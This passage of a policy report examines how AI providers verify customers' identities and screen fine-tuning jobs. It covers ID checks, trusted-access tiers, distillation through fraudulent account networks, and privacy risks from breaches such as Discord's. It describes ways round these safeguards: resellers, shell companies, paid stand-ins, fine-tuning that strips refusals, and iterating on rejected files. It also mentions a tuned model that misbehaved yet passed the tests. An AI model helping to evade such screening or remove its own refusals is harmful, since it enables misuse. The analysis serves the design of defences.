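OpenAI started a year earlier. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported in April 2025 that developers might soon have to verify their organisation to use some future models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm Forrester expected this to help OpenAI block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation.

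OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, and a product may require either or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person shows a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. A business gives its legal name, its address, an official number if OpenAI asks for one, and a description of its activities or its planned use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with tax or business records and screen the applicant for risk.

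A customer who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps their existing access, so the consequences are milder than at Anthropic. But OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot overturn them.

OpenAI requires verification for "certain products, features, models, or programs" and does not name fine-tuning among them. It has little reason to add fine-tuning now that it is closing the service.

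### Trusted access for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI applies stricter checks to customers who want a model to refuse less often. A request to analyse a piece of malware might come from a company defending its network or from a criminal improving an attack, and the wording may be the same. Under a program called Daybreak Trusted Access, OpenAI relaxes some refusals for applicants it has vetted. The program has two tiers, Blue and Red:

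| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations; individuals only by exception | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |

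OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security experience and the defensive work they plan to do. It considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

Individuals must be at least 18. They must also pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October 2026 they have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who turns off the extra account security or no longer has a qualifying key. To regain access, that person must repeat the identity check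 and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling their access, passing it on to their own customers, or testing systems without the owner's permission. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that the extra identification will not prevent all misuse and presents it as an addition to its other safeguards.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's checks begin with software that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. A business with many users can attach a code to each user, which lets OpenAI block one suspicious person without blocking the whole business. OpenAI cannot currently unblock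 a person's code.

Researchers who need a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences can apply to a special access program. OpenAI presents both this program and Daybreak as ways to use its models with fewer restrictions, but does not connect either with fine-tuning. It runs safety checks on fine-tuned models, but these do not screen the customer.

### Where the checks differ from a bank's

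Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a company's registration details and the ID of the person applying. Unlike banks, which have to find out who owns a company, neither lists owners' names as required information. The two companies may look up the owners themselves. Anthropic, at least, has a reason to, because its rules exclude foreign companies controlled from unsupported regions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) explains.

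In one of Anthropic's cases, MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, used a shell company to run a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The shell company had no obvious connection to MiniMax and did not disclose one. It could have provided a genuine registration number and an employee's genuine passport without revealing its parent company.

Anthropic also often checks identity later than a bank does. A bank checks before it starts monitoring a customer, while Anthropic often lets people use Claude and asks for identification when something looks wrong. This spares most customers the trouble, but the request may alert those who receive it that they are under suspicion. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them, whereas a reseller who gets an identity request can guess the reason and abandon the account. Because Anthropic also makes routine checks,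 the reseller can be less sure of the reason.

Repeated checks can catch problems that a single check at sign-up would miss, such as an account that has changed hands. OpenAI's security-key rule serves the same purpose by making it harder for anyone except the approved person to sign in. Analysts pointed out the limits of a single check soon after OpenAI announced its own. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared OpenAI's check with rules against money laundering and quoted one analyst who thought preventing misuse would also require profiling users.

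Banks set their tiers mainly by the risk of the customer, while OpenAI also considers the risk of the intended use. A bicycle shop can use a standard model for its emails without telling OpenAI much about itself, but a security firm that wants help with advanced attacks on its own network has to apply for Red.

Daybreak's approach would be harder to copy for fine-tuning. It works because customers who want fewer refusals have to ask for them. A fine-tuning customer could instead order an ordinary training job with data that trains the model to refuse less, so the provider would have to inspect the dataset or the tuned model to know that the customer belonged in a higher tier.

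### Thousands of fraudulent accounts

The best public evidence on how customers hide from AI companies concerns distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects when other companies secretly distill Claude on a large scale.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave these figures for five of them:

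| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period of the exchanges (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | No total | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

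The account figures for Moonshot and Zhipu come from ten-day periods, so they don't match the exchange totals exactly. Alibaba's total may also be much higher than the figure in the table. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts to the company, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The companies collected Claude's answers and trained their own models without using a hosted fine-tuning service. But a fine-tuning provider could face the same resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false names, often with fake or stolen payment details, and sell access to anyone. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. After it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

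These networks mostly show how easy it was to open thousands of accounts without an ID. They don't show that identity checks fail, because Anthropic published its February figures before it introduced the check and didn't state in its September report how many of the account holders had ever shown an ID.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who completed it, and somebody else may be using the account. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a criminal spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, the code that lets a company's software connect to the model. If Anthropic had checked the account holder's passport, it would have identified the victim of the theft.

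Resellers create the same difficulty on purpose. Anthropic investigated one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of these customers used Claude to write a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, at a state-associated laboratory. An identity check on the reseller would have revealed nothing about the laboratory.

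A reseller can also pay someone to verify an account and hand it over. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a Hong Kong news outlet found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to people in Indonesia. The sellers charged 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription, and didn't promise that the accounts wouldn't be banned later. A widely shared story about a seller who toured Indonesian villages by motorcycle to recruit people remains unconfirmed. The advertisements don't prove that such accounts work, but a stand-in with a genuine document and a matching face would be hard to detect with this kind of check.

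According to Antipov, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that its clients' checks had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often people fool the system.

Knowing who the user is may not reveal what that person intends. Anthropic described researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons. It concluded that software cannot reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. This is a good argument for checking more than a passport. A laboratory's reputation, its history on the platform and a record of its requests would all help, though a respected laboratory can also do dangerous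 research.

For fine-tuning, even good intentions are not enough, since the bicycle shop's harmless emails could still produce a dangerous model.

### A higher price for coming back

Supporters of identity checks could reply that imperfect checks are still useful, because a banned user can't replace a face and passport as easily as an email address. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person also makes reselling harder, since a reseller who needs a thousand verified accounts must find a thousand people.

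At an advertised price of 350 yuan each, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost roughly 1.75 million yuan, or about $250,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to pay again after every mass ban, and recruiting the people would take time.

By the same calculation, identity checks would do much less to deter harmful fine-tuning. Copying Claude takes millions of exchanges and therefore many accounts, whereas Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of a model's refusals. Someone who wants one harmful model needs only one account, and having to pay a stand-in $50 to pass the identity check would hardly deter them.

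The record is probably more useful against that person than the price is. A provider can use it to link one customer's training jobs, as the bank linked the five cash deposits, and to give investigators a name. Anthropic allows for disclosing verification data in response to valid legal process. If the name belongs to a paid stand-in, investigators can still ask that person who paid them.

Investigators have leads besides identity records. In February, Anthropic attributed campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, technical details of the requests and information from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers this way and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Identity records help most when a user has hidden these other traces, but a user that careful is also the most likely to have hired a stand-in to pass the identity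 check.

No public figures separate the effect of identity checks from that of other defences. EconoTimes reported that, as of 12 November, Anthropic had not released totals for checks or account closures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the data taken from Claude by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model produces before it answers. These limits reduce what copiers can take without requiring Anthropic to identify them.

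### Legitimate users who could not verify

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Russian citizens living abroad. One of them lives on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He reported that Anthropic blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar problems. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published the story.

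Anthropic's policy restricts where people use Claude and doesn't mention citizenship. A passport is poor evidence of whether someone complies, because it shows nationality but not where the holder lives. According to the complaints, the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country, so Anthropic may be treating the passport as a sign of residence when it has no better evidence, though this is a guess.

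Some users with Chinese passports told EconoTimes that they passed Anthropic's identity check and kept using Claude. Another reported passing on 31 October but losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Anthropic's updated rules on location and ownership took effect that day, which might explain the reversal.

At OpenAI, complaints are more often about the procedure. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose verification failed over the language of a document learned that he could not try again and that support staff could not reset the process. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a solo developer reported being rejected after the system had indicated success. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical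 fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

The complaints can't establish a false positive rate, because people who passed have little reason to post about it and outsiders can't tell whether a banned user had also broken a rule. One user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them. The letter didn't name the violations, so he had little to answer in an appeal, whereas a bank could at least have discussed the facts with him.

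People in unsupported countries cannot qualify, even if they are honest. OpenAI also warns that it may block people who use its service from a country that is not on its list. This resembles de-risking, in which banks turn away whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one. Some of the people excluded turn to resellers. Anthropic found that some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies as training data. A rule meant to keep Claude away from those companies therefore also helps supply them with training data, by pushing some users to resellers.

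## The Discord identity-document breach and the privacy cost of screening

A company that checks customers' identities ends up with a store of passports and driving licences that someone can steal. In September 2025 attackers reached such a store at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and tried to extort money from the company. Discord had collected the documents to check its users' ages, but an AI company that asks for a passport runs the same risk. A fine-tuning provider also takes on a risk that banks mostly avoid, because it has to read customers' files to screen their training jobs.

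### 70,000 identity documents at Discord

Discord estimated in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. All the victims had been in contact with its support or safety teams. The attackers may also have taken names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff, but not passwords or full card numbers.

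The attackers, however, claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, and to have taken 1.6 terabytes of data over 58 hours, according to Computing's *Discord admits compromise of 70,000 Online Safety Act proof-of-age IDs*. Discord called the numbers false and refused to pay a ransom, which reportedly started at $5 million. The attackers then posted some users' data on the messaging service Telegram, and a source with knowledge of the breach confirmed that the data was genuine, according to 404 Media's *The Discord Hack Is Every User's Worst Nightmare*. There is little doubt that the theft happened, but only Discord's own statement supports the figure of 70,000.

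It is also unclear whose systems failed. Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor. 5CA told SecurityWeek that nobody had hacked its systems and that it had never handled government IDs for Discord, though it suggested that human error might have played a part. Zendesk, which supplied the support software, also denied that attackers had compromised its systems, according to Briefly's *ID photos of 70,000 users may have been leaked, Discord says*.

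Discord had promised to delete ID scans once it had verified the user, as Biometric Update's *Over retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* pointed out. The stolen images came from appeals, in which an adult whom Discord had wrongly judged to be a child could send in a driving licence as proof of age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) that these uploads went through Discord's general support-ticket system. Discord evidently didn't keep its promise to delete the scans there, and its statement doesn't give a reason.

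Any check that makes mistakes needs an appeals process, and that process collects more documents when the check flags more honest customers. Anthropic introduced its ID requirement partly for appeals by users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's setup is safer than Discord's was in one respect, because the ID images stay with the verification company Persona instead of passing through a support inbox. Anthropic sets the time limit for deleting them but doesn't state it on its help page.

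Discord has since stopped working with the support contractor and moved age checks to specialised companies. EFF calls this an improvement, but notes that users still have little way to check whether their documents are deleted.

### Exposures at verification companies in 2026

Persona also checks ages for OpenAI, so a serious breach at Persona could affect customers of both AI companies. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an open server in February 2026. Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), wrote in *Post-incident review* that the files were source maps, which turn a website's compressed code back into something a programmer can read. Harris added that visitors' browsers already download the same code and that the server held no customer data. An engineer had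 set up the server for testing on 4 February. Persona shut it down on 16 February, 24 minutes after its security team heard about it.

No passports leaked, but the files drew attention to how many checks a verification company can run with one. The researchers counted 269 kinds, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press in categories such as terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that these are options and that no client necessarily needs them all. The count therefore doesn't show which checks an AI company has ordered.

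IDScan, which scans driving licences for businesses such as cannabis dispensaries, had a far worse breach, although no report names an AI company among its customers. A criminal marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million licences, and IDScan admitted that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from April to September 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*). IDScan's official filing lists only 13 million people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). The numbers may differ because some people had their licence scanned many times, or because IDScan has not identified everyone affected.

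The marketplace used Krebs's licence as a free sample, along with the ultraviolet and infrared images that document readers use to spot forgeries. Experts warned him that forgers could use such images as templates. A breach at one verification company can therefore make identity checks elsewhere less reliable.

IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change this. An industry group reviewed 26 companies with similar products and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reported that six members of Congress wrote to five verification companies, including Persona, on 23 November and urged them to collect, share and store less data.

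### Reading the customer's files

A bank's monitoring software checks payments, which may show that a clinic paid a laboratory but not what the laboratory found. A training file could contain the test results. A law firm might upload its clients' contracts, and a manufacturer its fault reports. Even the bicycle shop's old emails contain the names, addresses and complaints of people who have never heard of the fine-tuning provider.

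OpenAI and Microsoft both promise not to use such files to train their general models without permission. They differ in how they store and review customers' data:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Location of training data | Depends on the customer's regional settings and the service | The customer's own Azure account, in a region the customer chose; training may copy it elsewhere |
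| How long it stays | Until the customer deletes it or a chosen expiry date passes | Until the customer deletes it |
| Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons | Stores flagged prompts and answers for human review |
| Record of the tuned model's safety test | Not part of its retention rules | Only the verdict: deployable or not |

Many companies with confidential data use OpenAI's models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Fine-tuning doesn't qualify, and although OpenAI can leave an approved customer's content out of its abuse logs, it still stores the training file and the job's data until the customer deletes them. A hospital that relies on zero data retention would have to accept weaker protection for its training data.

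Microsoft describes human review in more detail. Software, including language models, first checks for signs of abuse. Employees can then see prompts and answers only if the system has flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern. A manager must approve the access, and employees in the European Economic Area (EEA) review material from models deployed there. These rules cover prompts and answers, with no mention of training files, which the hospital would most want to know about.

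Customers may also doubt that a provider handles their data the way it says it does. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven and concerns chats, not training files.

### How much to keep

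Screening works better when the screener keeps records for a long time. The bank could connect the shop owner's five cash deposits only because it had kept records of all of them. A provider that learns in June that a customer is using a tuned model for fraud would want to see the file the customer uploaded in January, and to know who the customer is and what else they have trained.

European data-protection law, by contrast, restricts how companies handle personal data. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect the data for specific, stated purposes and not use it later for anything incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows the company to process only the data it needs for those purposes. A related rule limits how long it may keep data that identifies people.

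How strict this is in practice depends on how broadly the company states its purpose. A provider that collects a passport photo only to confirm a customer's name has no use for it after the check, but one that collects it to investigate any abuse that might come to light later can argue for keeping it for years. Anthropic allows Persona to use the images for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. Improving fraud prevention has no natural end, so the deletion deadline matters more than the stated purpose.

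US regulations require banks to keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, but a fine-tuning provider usually has to choose a retention period and defend it.

OpenAI and Microsoft leave deletion to the customer, which is good for confidentiality but makes investigations harder. The bicycle shop will probably forget about its file, though, so its customers' addresses may sit on a server for years. Someone who has trained a model for fraud has a strong reason to delete the evidence. OpenAI's abuse logs give some protection against this, but normally for no more than 30 days.

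### Having a model read the data

A provider can have software review confidential files so that fewer people see them. OpenAI is trying this for ordinary use of its models under the name Private Safety Processing. OpenAI already ran automatic checks for customers with zero data retention, but these judged each exchange separately. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks become visible only across several exchanges.

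Under the new system, the customer's content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but cannot read the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal. Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

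The provider loses the ability to have a person check the model's decisions. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training jobs are harmful, and that a model flags nine of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. About 200 of the 209 alerts are then mistakes. A human reviewer could open the files and clear most of the honest customers. Without one, the provider must either reject all 209 jobs or ask the customers to show their data. Honest customers might well agree, but then someone reads the confidential files. The provider also finds it harder to learn from its mistakes, since nobody can look at the tenth harmful job and work out why the model missed it.

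Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of human review but continues to run automated checks. If those checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review or face limits on access. Most customers therefore avoid human review, but the request warns those suspected of abuse.

Automated review only partly addresses the privacy concerns of people named in the files. European law treats analysis by software as processing of personal data, so the provider still needs a lawful basis for it.

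### Testing in the customer's region

A hospital in Sweden may be willing to let a provider examine its data as long as the data stays in Europe. Microsoft tests tuned models in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's other Azure resources. It doesn't store training data for these tests.

Microsoft warned customers that it may copy their data and the resulting weights to another region unless they choose regional training, which it offered in two US regions and in Sweden. A customer who checks only where the safety test runs could therefore miss an earlier transfer.

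Moving the test does little to reduce detection, since the same test should give the same result in Sweden as in Texas. The restrictions around the test do more to weaken screening. If reviewers in one region cannot see another region's files, they may miss that a customer has spread related jobs across both. Because Microsoft keeps only the verdict, an investigator cannot later check which answers led to it without running the test again.

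Regional storage can directly reduce monitoring at OpenAI. For most regions outside the United States, OpenAI requires customers to have an arrangement that keeps their content out of its abuse logs. In Europe, it also accepts arrangements that let it keep some content for safety checks.

### Deleting early

Deletion is the most reliable protection against theft. Craig Keefner, an analyst who tracks identity-scanning companies, told Krebs that a kiosk that keeps nothing cannot become the source of a breach like IDScan's. Discord's experience shows that deletion has to cover every copy, including those in appeals and support messages.

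A provider can delete a lot of identity-document data without losing much. It needs to know that a real person passed the check and whether that person has other accounts. A name, a date and a code derived from the document number would cover most of this. Without the image, the provider can't re-examine an old passport after learning about a new type of forgery, and it has less to give the police. But a passport image doesn't show whether a training job is harmful, so deleting it doesn't weaken the other checks.

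Deleting training files has greater drawbacks. If the provider later improves its screening, it can't apply the new version to files that no longer exist, nor can it check whether several small jobs that each looked harmless are harmful in combination. Keeping a digital fingerprint of each file would let the provider recognise an identical upload, but an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if the customer edits one word. A provider could reasonably delete files from jobs that pass every check and keep flagged ones for longer, though it would then lose the evidence on any harmful jobs it had missed.

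### Proving a fact without showing the document

McConvey (2026) writes in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving digital credentials. These credentials let a customer prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without handing over a licence that also shows an address.

In one common design, a government office lists the facts about a person, a₁ to aₙ. It attaches a random number rᵢ to each fact and scrambles the two together with a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

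$$h_i = H(r_i, a_i)$$

The office then signs the list of scrambled values and gives everything to the customer. To prove one fact, the customer sends the provider the signed list, that fact and its random number. The provider computes the scrambled value itself, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The random numbers prevent the provider from uncovering the other facts by guessing, for example by trying every possible date of birth.

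The signed list looks the same each time it is used, so companies could compare records and follow a customer from one service to another. Issuing a fresh credential for each use prevents this, but then a provider can't tell that a banned customer has come back or that one person is behind several training jobs. A compromise is to give each person a different code for each provider and keep that code the same every time they use that provider. The provider could then limit each person to one account and connect that person's jobs, but it would not have a name to give investigators unless the law allowed the issuer to reveal it.

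A credential also wouldn't stop a paid stand-in, who could lend it out as easily as a passport, and it wouldn't help customers whose governments don't issue one. The question is theoretical for now at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both ask for physical documents.

A hospital could use the same technique to prove that it is licensed without identifying the employee who signed up, but this could not replace an inspection of the hospital's training file.

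## Microsoft's and OpenAI's checks on training data and tuned models

Microsoft and OpenAI each scan the customer's file before training starts and test the tuned model before the customer can use it. Their guides describe the procedure but give no detection rate or false positive rate. Most of what outsiders know about the checks' mistakes comes from customers who posted an error message and asked for help.

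### Microsoft's scan of the training file

Microsoft announced both checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. AliciaFrame (2024) explained in the Microsoft blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* that the company added them because customers were afraid of accidentally removing a model's protections and because it wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting a powerful model for harm.

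The scan looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It also grades how severe the content is, and the job fails only if its severity exceeds a set limit. For example, one of the bicycle shop's old emails might describe a rider's injuries after a brake failed. That is mildly violent content, and a sensible limit would allow it.

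If the scan finds something above the limit, training doesn't start. Microsoft sends the customer a message listing the categories, such as hate and self-harm, and asks them to fix the data. It doesn't charge for the failed job.

Customers can't change the limit. Microsoft lets some organisations loosen the content filters on a model in use, but not the scan of the training file. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described one such organisation that was training a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The scan rejected its data with a count of 70 under violence. Deleting those examples wasn't a solution because the classifier needed them.

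Microsoft already knew something about this customer from approving it for looser filters. A bank would use such knowledge to decide how closely to examine a transaction. A fixed limit applies equally to an approved organisation and an anonymous newcomer. That makes it simpler to run and harder for customers to talk their way around, but it also blocks some legitimate work entirely.

### Microsoft's test of the tuned model

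If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it with simulated conversations, as it does with its untuned models. The test covers the same four categories as the scan. If the share of harmful answers in any category is above an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model, and Microsoft tells them which categories the model failed. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in this case either. Fine-tuning GPT-4 cost $102 an hour at launch.

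Testing the tuned model could help the bicycle shop, whose emails would pass the scan but might still weaken the model's refusals. Microsoft's advice after a failed test, to review the training data and resubmit the job, would help much less, because the shop could read every email and find nothing wrong. It would do better to add some examples of refusals, which reduced the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiment but did not completely repair it.

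The four categories also leave out many kinds of misuse. A tuned model can write convincing messages for a bank fraud without producing anything violent, sexual or hateful, or mentioning self-harm. A pass in these categories is therefore weak evidence that a model won't help with fraud or malicious software. Microsoft may test for more than its guide lists, and it has other ways to catch a fraudster once the model is in use.

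Free retries are fair to an honest customer whose file fails by mistake, but they also let a dishonest one keep revising a file, using the failed categories as a hint each time. Microsoft could limit this by counting each customer's failed jobs, though the count is only reliable if Microsoft can verify who each customer is.

### OpenAI's two checks

The 2026 OpenAI developer forum thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* includes a customer's event log for one job. OpenAI's service validated the file and queued the job within a second. Training ran for about 45 minutes. The service created the tuned model, then began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies to decide whether the customer could use it.

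OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes the test of the tuned model but not the scan of the file. The main public evidence about the scan is the error message that rejected customers quote. It gives two possible grounds for blocking a file: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. Counting bad examples would be enough to establish the first ground, but the second requires some assessment of the file as a whole. The message doesn't specify which ground applied.

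OpenAI says the test of the tuned model covers 13 categories, including hate, harassment with threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, and sexual content involving minors. One category, "illicit", covers advice on committing crimes such as shoplifting, so OpenAI's published list covers more than Microsoft's. Some of the definitions are no use to a customer. OpenAI defines "advice" as advice that violates its policies, and "sensitive" as sensitive data that violates its policies.

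Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. The job record shows the customer which categories failed. OpenAI also tells customers to test the model for their own use, even if it passes.

Testing more categories catches more kinds of harm but also gives an acceptable model more chances to fail. Suppose that a harmless model has a 1% chance of wrongly failing in each category, and that the errors are independent. The share of harmless models that fail at least one of k categories is

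$$1-(1-0.01)^k$$

With Microsoft's four categories, that comes to about 4%. With OpenAI's thirteen, it is about 12%, or roughly 1,200 rejections in 10,000 honest jobs. The 12% figure is too high for this example because the errors would overlap. A model that wrongly fails on hate will often fail on threatening hate as well. To add categories without adding false alarms, a provider has to make each threshold more lenient.

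OpenAI's checks have let seriously damaged models through, including a GPT-4.1 model that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code. Insecure code isn't among the test's 13 categories. The test might still have caught the broader misbehaviour, but many of the model's answers remained normal, and a model that misbehaves only occasionally can pass a test that allows some failures.

### Judging an answer with its question

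A filter that checks each message separately can flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones. It would allow the answer "Yes, that amount is safe" to a question about painkillers, where it could be fatal, just as it would to a question about watering a plant.

A scan can also make the opposite mistake and reject data meant for training a classifier. A company that wants to detect hate speech needs a file of hateful messages, each paired with a short answer such as "hateful". Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce the answers, not the messages before them, so this model would learn to apply the label. But a filter that scans all the text alike would treat the file as hate speech. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explains how its scan weighs questions against answers, so this is only a possible explanation for rejections like the one Ayala described.

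Reading the whole conversation helps, but some harmful examples still get through. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, examined guardrail models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In one of their examples, a guardrail model passed a conversation in which the user asked for help attacking an FBI database and received it. They attribute such mistakes to giving each example a single verdict, since an answer can be harmless in one sentence and harmful in the next.

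Their alternative is to keep the example and control how much the model learns from each part of it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token of the training answer, the guardrail model judges whether the answer so far is heading somewhere safe. This gives a score s between 0 and 1, which Peng and colleagues call STAR. A simplified form of the training objective for one answer is

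$$\sum_t \Big[\, s_t\,\big(-\log p(a_t \mid u, a_{<t})\big) \;+\; (1-s_t)\, D\big(p \,\|\, p_0\big) \Big]$$

u is the user's message, aₜ is the token at position t, and p₀ is the model before fine-tuning. The left-hand term is ordinary fine-tuning. The function D measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's, so minimising it keeps the two close. The model mostly copies the customer's answer where s is 0.95, and mostly stays as it was where s is 0.05, in which case the original model would probably have refused.

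Peng and colleagues tested this method, called DSS, on the hardest case for a provider: a malicious customer, and no trusted safe data to mix in. They measured safety with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They compared DSS with simply removing flagged examples and with Deep Token, an earlier method that protects the opening of an answer:

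| Training method | Safety score (AdvBench) | Ability score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.27 | 47.18 |
| Removing flagged examples | 79.23 | 47.26 |
| Deep Token | 51.54 | 46.52 |
| DSS | 89.42 | 47.34 |

Removing flagged examples accounts for most of the gain, so filters are useful despite their flaw. DSS then roughly halves the remaining failures, from about 21 points to 11, which is still a lot for a model that a provider would give to someone it has reason to distrust. The differences on MMLU are too small to matter, and MMLU doesn't measure whether a model learned the customer's own task.

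DSS would help honest customers whose files contain a few doubtful lines. Microsoft and OpenAI reject such a file, whereas a provider using DSS would train the model on it but limit what the model learns from those lines. After a false alarm, the model would still learn less than the customer paid for, and without an error message the customer might not find out why. The provider would have to report which passages it had discounted, with the usual risk of helping dishonest customers.

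The method also depends on the guardrail model detecting harmful content in the training data. The bicycle shop's emails would score close to 1 throughout, so the training would be much like ordinary fine-tuning, and the tuned model would still need the test at the end.

### Files that passed the public moderation tool

OpenAI's public Moderation API scores text for harmful content. Customers often use it to look for the offending lines in files that OpenAI has rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a forum thread from October 2025, a customer did this with a file that OpenAI had rejected for GPT-4.1 mini and several related models. The customer found nothing that scored above 0.001, on a scale that runs to 1. OpenAI accepted the same file for GPT-3.5.

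*Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, from August 2025, contains a similar complaint, though its author says in one place that the tool flagged nothing and in another that it flagged almost nothing. The author asked whether OpenAI had a hidden limit on the combined risk of all the examples. The wording of the error message makes that plausible.

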